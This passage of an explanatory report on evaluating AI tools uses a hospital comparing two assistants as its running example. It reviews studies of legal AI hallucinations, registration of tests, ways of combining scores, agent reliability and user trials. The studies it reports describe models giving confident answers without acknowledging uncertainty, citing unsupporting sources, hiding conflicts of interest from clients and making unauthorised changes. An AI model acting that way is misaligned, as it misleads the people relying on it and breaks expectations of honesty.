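Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI tied at 34 hallucinations, but a team that could drop questions after seeing the results could put either tool ahead. Without the 20 questions on how one Supreme Court decision treated another, Lexis+ AI has 26 hallucinations and Ask Practical Law AI has 34. Without the 19 questions on disagreements between federal courts, Lexis+ AI has 31 and Ask Practical Law AI has 27.

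On the 22 false-premise questions, GPT-4 gave 20 accurate answers, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool gave 16 each, and Ask Practical Law AI gave one. Grading was lenient on these questions, since a reply that no relevant case could be found counted as correct. Some premises were also absurd, so they were probably easier to spot than a real lawyer's mistake.

The researchers also looked for the causes of the hallucinations. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, while poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI. They based these categories partly on failures they saw in the answers, so this part of the study is best read as exploratory. The results are still useful to a developer, because better search would help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool.

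### What registration secured

Registering the study protected it from the suspicion that the researchers had picked questions they knew the tools would fail. While preparing the study, they asked the tool Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool replied that she dissented because of her views on copyright. The article includes this answer, the study's best-known example, as an illustration but excludes it from the results because the researchers had tried the question before registering the study.

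The record also lets readers see where a study departed from its plan. Magesh and colleagues disclose that they had tried one of the questions, on abortion law, before registering it. They also edited 15 questions after registration, ten of them to clarify that they were about a federal court. The registration allowed minor edits. Without the 15 questions, the reported hallucination rates fall by between one and four percentage points, to 39% for GPT-4, 31% for Westlaw's tool, 16% for Lexis+ AI and 15% for Ask Practical Law AI, so the edits made little difference to the comparison.

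### Which product was the fair one to test?

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's tool and compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters' own guides, templates and articles. As the legal technology site LawSites reported, critics objected that these were different kinds of product. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked Westlaw's tool the Ginsburg question and got a correct answer. Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research it was not intended for.

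Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. He thought the refusals illustrated the study's main complaint, that outsiders had almost no way to check the companies' claims. The article adds that Thomson Reuters marketed its Practical Law database for general legal research. The company granted access after the first results came out, and on May 30 the researchers added the tool to their public summary, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024).

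The critics were right that the choice of product mattered, since Westlaw's tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. But it also hallucinated about twice as often, so the fairer comparison still did not support the company's claims. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis had advertised the finding that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but against Westlaw's tool the ratio is about one and a half.

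Registering which products a team will test doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. In this case, registration did help the researchers correct their selection. The questions were already fixed when the researchers gained access to Westlaw's tool, so they could not have written new ones to make it fail.

The hospital can avoid a similar dispute by sending both vendors its plan, without the questions, a few weeks before the test. Each vendor can then tell the team if it has chosen the wrong product or setting. A later complaint about the choice would carry less weight.

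### The vendors' other objections

Thomson Reuters also disputed the figures. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, as saying internal tests found about 90% accuracy, based on how customers use the tool. In the company's reply to the updated study, Dahn encouraged customers to compare products themselves and wrote that many had chosen Westlaw after doing so.

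The questions could explain part of the gap between 90% and 42%. Magesh and colleagues made theirs difficult on purpose and say their rates are not estimates for all legal queries. They wanted to test the companies' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and difficult questions can do that.

However, a different mix of the same four groups could not produce 90%, because Westlaw's tool was accurate only 73% of the time on its best group, false premises. Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would give only 67%. Thomson Reuters must have used easier questions, a looser definition of an error, or both. If it had published a plan before its tests, readers could have seen which.

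LexisNexis objected to the definition. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports the company's statement that the researchers had not contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. Jeff Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, told LawSites that the study defined hallucination more broadly. He maintained that the tool's linked citations were hallucination-free, meaning that the links lead to real documents.

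Magesh and colleagues answer that, under this narrow definition, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be "hallucination-free". Their definition is closer to what a lawyer needs, because a real case that doesn't support the answer is harder to spot than an invented one. But it counts both false statements and bad citations as hallucinations. The hospital should keep reporting the two separately, which would also avoid an argument over what "hallucination" means.

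*How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) argues that the discussion also neglected how much damage errors do. Dahn had a commercial reason to change the subject, but the point is fair, because the study counts a false aside in the same way as a wrong statement of the law.

That rule also penalizes long answers, as LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) notes. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rates were 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. If errors were spread evenly through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate to about 31%. On this rough estimate, length explains a little less than half of the gap.

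The tools also kept changing. LexisNexis released a new version in late April 2024, just after the tests of its product ended, and Magesh and colleagues say their results may not apply to the new version. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* was still quoting the 2024 figures in April 2026. A law firm choosing a tool today needs a test of the version it would buy.

### Two scoring decisions that remain debatable

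The researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless necessary, to answer precisely and to cite cases. They say this made its answers comparable with those of the legal tools, which give citations and concrete statements. But an instruction not to hedge also discourages a model from answering "I don't know". GPT-4 gave incomplete answers to 8% of the questions, compared with 18% to 63% for the legal tools.

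This could have exaggerated the advantage of the legal tools. If a more neutral instruction had led GPT-4 to decline 21 of the 87 questions on which it hallucinated, it would have matched Westlaw's tool; to match Lexis+ AI, it would have had to decline 53. The finding that Lexis+ AI hallucinated less than GPT-4 is therefore fairly safe, but the same finding for Westlaw's tool depends more on the prompt. Testing GPT-4 with two registered prompts, one of them neutral, would have shown how much the prompt affected the comparison.

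The treatment of partial answers is also open to question. The graders originally had a separate code for answers that contained nothing false but left out something relevant or missed the substance of the question. In the final analysis, the researchers counted these as correct, so the 65% accuracy of Lexis+ AI may include answers that a lawyer would find inadequate. An answer that missed the substance is also hard to distinguish from one that was true but unhelpful, which the researchers counted as a refusal.

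For the hospital, the rule for scoring partial answers could change the result. Suppose a pharmacist asks for the highest dose of M and whether the patient can also take antibiotic N, and the answer gives only the dose. The team could reasonably score this answer as correct or as incomplete. It should register its choice, count partial answers separately, and publish the totals under both scoring rules.

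### The case for and against registration

Hofman and colleagues argue for pre-registration in predictive modelling, where researchers train a program to forecast an outcome and then test it on data not used in training. The test is valid only if they use those data once. A benchmark team should keep its practice questions separate from its final ones for the same reason.

One proposal is to register the evaluation in two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome they will predict, how they will prepare the data, and how they will measure success. After finishing the model but before testing it, they record its details, any changes to the first plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

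Six PhD students tried pre-registration in 90-minute sessions, where they had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey that offered 12 possible ways to measure it. Several at first listed options they might try, and had to be reminded to commit to a plan. One later decided that another way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept to the registered one. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure.

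However, when the researchers asked the six participants what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described steps that reused the test data. People evidently don't learn from a form why the rule exists. The trial also had no comparison group and was too small to show that registration makes results more accurate.

The most common objection to pre-registration is that it takes time and effort. For a hospital, the extra work should be modest, because it needs the questions, scoring guide and analysis plan anyway. Most of the extra work is making decisions early that the team would otherwise put off. Registration is also more valuable to a hospital than to a company that collects new data every day. Hofman and colleagues expect such a company to discover eventually that its model does worse than the test suggested. The hospital has 120 questions and may sign a contract for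 several years based on them.

AI systems change so quickly that a detailed plan can be out of date before the test begins. Magesh and colleagues noticed that answers changed even during their study, particularly those from Lexis+ AI. Staged registration partly solves this problem. The hospital can register its questions, scores and exclusions first, then use its practice questions to settle the prompt and the scoring guide. Just before the final test, it registers the prompt, the guide and the exact versions of A and B. It could also repeat a few practice questions at the end of the week to check whether either system has changed.

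A registered study can include exploratory work as long as the report labels it, though some researchers fear that a fixed plan would prevent discoveries. If the pharmacists notice that most of A's errors involve children's doses, they should report it, but they need new questions to confirm the pattern. One of the students worried that registration would have ruled out an earlier project of his, which had produced important insights into how language models behave, but he then realised that the project had been exploratory and would not have needed registration.

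A registered plan can also turn out to be wrong. If the product information for M changes during the test, scoring against the registered reference answer would mark correct answers wrong. The team should change the reference answer, give the date and reason, and publish the scores under both versions. Hofman and colleagues stress that deviating from the plan does not invalidate a study if readers can see the deviation.

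The hardest objection to answer is that nobody may check whether a team departed from its plan without saying so, or ran the whole test before registering it. Hofman and colleagues accept that registration depends on honest authors and attentive readers. They also point out that the people most willing to register may be those who were already careful, in which case registration would improve few results. One of the students suggested automatic, dated logs of each step. The hospital could keep such logs and ask a pharmacist from another hospital to compare them with the plan and the report. The comparison would take a few hours, and is far more likely to happen if the hospital arranges it before the test.

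In a registered report, a stricter form of pre-registration, reviewers judge the plan before the researchers run the experiment, and a journal can agree to publish the results whatever they turn out to be. This makes disappointing results less likely to go unpublished. Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried the format in 2020 and 2021. Registered reports need qualified reviewers, while ordinary pre-registration needs only a third party to date the document. Wagner's registered pilot on false premises shows that ordinary pre-registration is feasible for a small AI evaluation.

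Registering a poor test does not make it a good one, whatever form the registration takes. A hospital could register a plan to compare A and B on licensing exam questions, follow it exactly, and still learn little about how they would perform on a ward. Reviewers may notice such a fault while the team can still correct it, so it is worth showing the plan to a few ward pharmacists before registering it.

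## From separate scores to a decision

A team can follow its registered plan exactly and still give the decision-maker conflicting scores. In the invented test, A leads on two of the three main scores, and B is far ahead on the third.

| Invented score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: correct answers to the 75 questions with known answers | 76% | 72% |
| Sources: claims that the citations fully support | 90% | 70% |
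| False premises corrected | 40% | 80% |

The chief pharmacist can use these scores separately, or the team can combine them. The usual methods for combining them differ mainly in whether a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another.

| Method | What somebody has to decide | Can strength offset weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Nothing in advance, since each reader weighs the scores | The reader decides |
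| Weighted average | How much each dimension counts | Yes |
| Minimum scores | The lowest acceptable score on each dimension | No |
| Expected cost | How often each error happens in use, and how much harm it does | Yes, in proportion to the harm |

### Profiles and weighted averages

A profile reports each score separately, as the first table does. If one system were at least as good as the other on every row, readers could choose it without weighting the scores. When the systems lead on different rows, two sensible readers can reach opposite conclusions from the same profile without having to explain why.

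A weighted average makes the trade-off explicit. The team chooses weights that add up to 1, multiplies each score by its weight, and adds the results. With equal weights, B leads 74.0 to 68.7. With weights of 0.4 for facts, 0.4 for sources and 0.2 for false premises, A leads 74.4 to 72.8.

The second set of weights makes one point on sources worth two points on false premises, so A's 20-point lead on sources cancels its 40-point deficit on false premises. Its overall lead comes entirely from the 4-point gap on facts, which could easily be luck.

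Averages also depend on the scale of each score. Some teams rescale every dimension so that the best system gets 100 and the worst gets 0. A would then score 100, 100 and 0, and B would score 0, 0 and 100. With equal weights, A would now lead by 67 to 33, because rescaling makes a 4-point gap count as much as a 40-point one. When comparing only a few systems, averaging the original percentages is safer.

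### Minimum scores

A minimum score on each dimension prevents a good result on sources from offsetting a bad one on false premises. If the minimum is 75%, both systems fail, because A scored 40% on false premises and B scored 72% on facts and 70% on sources. Rejecting both is legitimate, since the pharmacists can keep using the official product information.

The result depends heavily on the minimum the team sets. At 70%, B just passes and A still fails. The team also has no reason to use the same minimum for every dimension. Pharmacists can spot a missing citation more easily than a mistake in their own question, so the hospital could reasonably set a higher minimum for false premises than for sources.

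Small samples make pass-or-fail decisions unreliable when a system's true score is near the minimum. A system that corrects 80% of false premises in the long run still has a 22% chance of missing a 75% minimum on 25 questions, while one that corrects only 65% has a 17% chance of passing. The hospital could require the whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum, but a system would then have to correct at least 23 of the 25 premises to pass. A less drastic solution is to ask more questions on any dimension where a system scores close to the minimum.

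### Expected cost

To calculate expected harm, the team multiplies the number of errors of each kind by the harm one such error does, then adds up the results. To do this, the team must estimate how often each kind of question comes up in practice.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 real questions rest on a false premise, and that each system does as well on the other 980 as on the 75 questions with known answers. Suppose also that 10% of A's answers and 30% of B's lack a supporting source for their main point. The unit of loss is the few minutes a pharmacist needs to look something up, and an error counts as 20 units.

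| Invented result per 1,000 questions | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers where the premise was sound | 235 | 78 |
| False premises left uncorrected | 12 | 4 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 196 |
| Answers without a supporting source | 100 | 241 |
| Total cost | 5,040 | 2,077 |

B does less than half as much harm as A, even though A is more accurate, because an abstention leads only to a look-up that takes a few minutes. B still does less harm than A as long as an error is more than about twice as harmful as a look-up.

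False premises, which decided the weighted average, hardly matter here, because they account for only 12 of A's 247 errors.

A system can have a low total and still make rare, catastrophic errors. If a system recommended a fatal dose once in 10,000 questions, and the team counted that error as equal to 1,000 look-ups, it would add only 100 units per 1,000 questions, the same as 100 missing sources. The hospital should therefore first apply a minimum standard for serious errors, then compare expected totals only among the systems that pass.

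### Does the ranking survive?

Before relying on a weighted average, the team should check which weights would reverse it. A leads B by 4 points on facts and 20 on sources, and trails by 40 on false premises, so A has the higher average when

4 × (weight of facts) + 20 × (weight of sources) > 40 × (weight of false premises)

If false premises get more than a third of the weight, B leads however the team divides the rest. If they get less than one-eleventh, A leads. Between those limits, the leader depends on how much of the remaining weight goes to sources. B leads in about 61% of all possible sets of weights and A in 39%, so this ranking is not robust.

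The team should then allow for sampling error. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the standard errors of the gaps between the systems on the three dimensions, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, the standard error of the gap in the weighted average is approximately

√(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + w₃²s₃²)

The standard error for facts was 6.1 points. Suppose it is 3 points for sources and 12.6 for false premises, where the last figure assumes that both systems corrected eight of the same premises. With equal weights, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 points in A's favour to 15 in B's. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it runs from 9 points in A's favour to 6 in B's. Both intervals include zero, so neither set of weights gives a clear winner.

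The formula treats errors on the three dimensions as independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, because the same answers supply the facts score and much of the sources score, so the real intervals may be wider. The separate scores support firmer conclusions than the averages do, since B is clearly better on false premises and A on sources.

The weights also depend on whom the team asks. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, which describes a benchmark of language models for Dutch government, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) asked experts at the City of Amsterdam and users of its internal chatbot what mattered to them. Six of the seven experts who replied gave inclusion the highest possible rating. The 429 users put quality and factuality first by a large margin and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower. The hospital could ask ward pharmacists, doctors and the safety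 officer for weights before the test, then check whether the same system scores highest with each group's weights.

### How published benchmarks handle several scores

Some benchmarks report an average score, as the FACTS Leaderboard does for its four parts. Samson and colleagues instead report each dimension separately for 31 models. Their six dimensions are factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. They also score two common tasks, simplifying and summarising text.

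The format of the public overview was chosen after interviews with 18 people who build, manage or make policy for the city's AI systems. Even technical staff found raw benchmark scores hard to interpret, and some said they would be tempted simply to pick the highest. The overview therefore groups quality scores into five bands, shows bias separately for age, disability, gender and origin, and gives cost and energy use as actual amounts.

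The honesty test contains 530 Dutch prompts that a model cannot or should not simply answer. They involve outdated information, incorrect premises, missing information, narrow specialist knowledge, and images or other material that a text model can't handle. Language models drafted the prompts and people checked them. A panel of three model judges then decided whether each reply acknowledged the problem.

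| Model | Factuality | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

GPT-5 had the best factuality score and the worst honesty score of all the models. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty, and no model got beyond the third of the five honesty bands. The researchers ran the models with as little reasoning as possible, so the scores may differ in ordinary use. The model should acknowledge a limit in its answer to each of the 530 prompts, so needless caution does not lower the score.

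An average would have hidden much of this. For some of their charts, Samson and colleagues average the bands for factuality, honesty, simplification and summarisation. GPT-5 is in bands 4, 1, 4 and 2, averaging 2.75. EuroLLM 9B, a small European model, is in bands 1, 2, 4 and 5, so it averages 3 and scores higher than GPT-5 despite being in the lowest band for factuality. The researchers recommend using their overview to draw up a shortlist, then testing those models on the actual task.

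*FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finance, also reports each dimension separately. It tested 11 models on 15,680 items covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency and the ability to draw new conclusions from financial reports. One truthfulness test removed the relevant numbers from financial documents, so the right response was to decline to answer.

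A bank that compared GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini only on financial calculations would have found almost no difference, with 63.9% and 64.0% correct. But when the numbers were missing, GPT-4.1 mini confidently gave an answer 34% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

No model was best at everything. Only o4-mini resisted the most effective attempt to make models help with financial crime. DeepSeek-V3 did well at treating industries evenly. Fin-R1, a small model specialised in finance, did well on fairness to individual borrowers but got only 32% of the calculations right.

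To test transparency, Hu and colleagues told each model that it owned a stake in a company and checked whether this changed its predictions about the company's share price. All 11 models had serious weaknesses in putting the client's interests first and disclosing conflicts of interest. A bank that set a strict minimum on disclosure might have had to reject every model. If it had averaged the scores instead, good scores elsewhere could have hidden the problem. The models date from 2025, so a hospital or bank choosing today would need new results.

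### Accuracy and reliability

A system can also be accurate on average but behave differently each time. Princeton University researchers calculated twelve measures of reliability for the study of AI agents mentioned earlier, which included 14 models and over 500 runs. The published paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

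The twelve measures belong to four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and technical faults.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as making an unauthorised change, and how much harm results.

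The researchers used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 customer-service tasks in τ-bench that have verified answers. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tested each agent with five rewordings of each task and with deliberate faults in its tools, and asked it to rate its confidence after finishing.

If p is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents are each 80% accurate. One always completes the same 80% of tasks, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. Staff can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

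Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although calibration and safety did improve in recent models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

An agent that succeeds every time is also perfectly consistent, so accuracy and reliability can differ only so much. Current agents still fail often enough for the difference to matter. The study covered only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and a model judged the safety violations, so the gap may be larger or smaller for questions about medicines.

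Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally in their overall score, and advise users to choose other weights if their situation calls for it. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard limit, because an average would hide rare catastrophes. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into full use.

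How high those minimums should be depends on whether a person checks the output. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful to a pharmacist who reviews every answer, but it would be unacceptable if its answers went straight into prescriptions.

### When good answers don't lead to good decisions

A benchmark usually gives the system a complete, clearly worded question and grades the reply. In real use, the user has to decide what to ask, understand the reply and act on it. They may leave out an important fact, overlook a warning or accept a wrong answer, and none of this affects the benchmark score.

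*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in a preregistered trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Each participant received up to two scenarios, chose what to do, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

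| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

In the transcripts, information appears to have been lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, far less often than when they received the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, participants left necessary details out of their first message. Participants then often failed to use correct suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were relevant, and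 participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One model reply correctly advised emergency care, while the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

Ordinary benchmarks did not predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. Simulated patients did not predict the failures either. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results across scenarios had no clear relationship to those of real people.

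The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its models are now old. Participants were also only imagining an illness. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher benchmark scores alone don't show that people using these models make better decisions. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release.

### Trials with students and professionals

Results for people with medical training vary a lot. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) calls the earlier evidence from realistic settings limited and mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians who used the model gained only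 a small part of its advantage.

A 2026 trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found a much larger benefit. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The model may have helped most where the students lacked knowledge, so experienced specialists would probably gain less.

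*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) reports on 13 Spanish family physicians who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

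The assistant's mistakes may also have influenced the physicians. When its main suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched that suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear from this trial how serious the over-reliance was.

The 12-point benefit probably overstates what the assistant would add in a clinic, because physicians in the comparison group could not look anything up. The assistant used GPT-4o, and at least one author lists an affiliation with OpenAI, which makes the model.

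A good record can make people less careful. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, the supposed AI system was set up to give the right answer in the first ten cases so that the radiologists would trust it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, when a later suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, a steeper drop than among very experienced radiologists.

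An invented example shows what this could mean for A and B. Suppose a pharmacist gets 90% of questions right when she works alone, as she does whenever the system abstains. She gets 98% right when the system gives her a correct answer, but only 60% when it gives her a wrong one.

With A, which is right 76% of the time and wrong 24%, her expected accuracy is

0.76 × 98% + 0.24 × 60% = 88.9%

With B, which is right 72% of the time, abstains 20% and is wrong 8%, it is

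0.72 × 98% + 0.20 × 90% + 0.08 × 60% = 93.4%

Although A has the better accuracy score, it would make her slightly less accurate than she is without help, while B would make her more accurate. The hospital can replace the invented percentages with measured ones by having pharmacists answer practice questions with and without each system. Some of each system's answers need to be wrong, because otherwise the exercise can't measure over-reliance.

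### Field testing and monitoring

In announcing AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST also acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. In a pilot called ARIA 0.1, NIST (2025) combined benchmark-style tests with red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, and field testing with ordinary users. It collected experts' judgements and users' impressions, and arranged them in "measurement trees" that show how the separate results feed into a summary.

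A newer draft, AI 200-2, helps organisations design assessments for their own purposes. NIST announced it on August 7, 2026, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with comments due by October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft's four-stage method starts from an organisation's objectives and produces "Events" and "Tools". These supply data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) emphasises the framework's flexibility.

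For the hospital, the 120-question test could be one event, the exercise with practice questions a second, and a trial on two wards a third. All three could supply data on whether staff notice wrong answers. Even with the framework, the hospital still has to choose weights or minimum scores, because it has to decide what results it would accept.

A cautious field test would begin with the system answering copies of real questions while staff work as usual and do not see its replies. This shows, without putting patients at risk, whether the questions and error rates resemble those in the benchmark. Next, pharmacists on a few wards could use the system while a colleague independently checks every answer about a dose or interaction. The team should record the pharmacist's question, the system's answer and the pharmacist's final advice, because errors can enter at each step.

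Monitoring has to continue after adoption because vendors update their products, medicines change and staff start asking different questions. NIST (2026) reviewed current practice in its report AI 800-4, drawing on three workshops and the research literature. It found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

Incident reports miss errors that nobody notices, so the hospital should also check a random sample of answers. Suppose that B's rate of wrong answers is 8%, pharmacists check 100 answers a month, and the team investigates whenever 14 or more are wrong. If the error rate stays at 8%, this rule raises a false alarm about once every three years. If the error rate doubles to 16%, the rule has about a 75% chance of raising an alarm in the first month.

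A single case of a rarer, more serious error should be enough to start an investigation. The team should also decide in advance who can switch the system off, and should rerun the benchmark after every major update.

### What the report should tell the decision-maker

In its comment on AI 800-2, Princeton University asked for evaluation reports to give scores for each dimension, variation between runs, the effect of changes in wording, and the worst results as well as the average. It also wanted claims to specify whether a person will check the system's output. A report for the chief pharmacist should include these points:

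- The decision that the test is meant to inform, and the people who will use the system.
- The exact versions and settings of the systems, and the dates of the test.
- The number of questions of each kind, where they came from, and what they leave out.
- Each dimension's score as a count and a percentage, with its confidence interval.
- Every serious error in full, with a pharmacist's view of what could have happened to the patient.
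- The minimum scores, who set them and when, and which systems met them.
- Any combined score, with the weights that would reverse the ranking.
- How often the graders agreed, and how the team checked any model judge.
- How much answers varied when the team repeated or reworded a question.
- All departures from the registered plan.
- Results from people using the system, or a clear statement that nobody has tested this yet.
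- The conditions for a trial, the plan for monitoring, and the date of the next test.

Most readers will look only at the first page, so it should state the result in plain words. For the invented test, it might read: "A corrected 10 of 25 false premises and B corrected 20. A supported 90% of its claims with sources and B supported 70%. We cannot tell from this test which system answers more questions correctly, but A gave 18 wrong answers and B gave 6. Neither system reached our minimum of 75% on every score. We recommend against using A. If the vendor first improves B's citations, B could enter a supervised trial on two wards, where a second pharmacist checks every dose."
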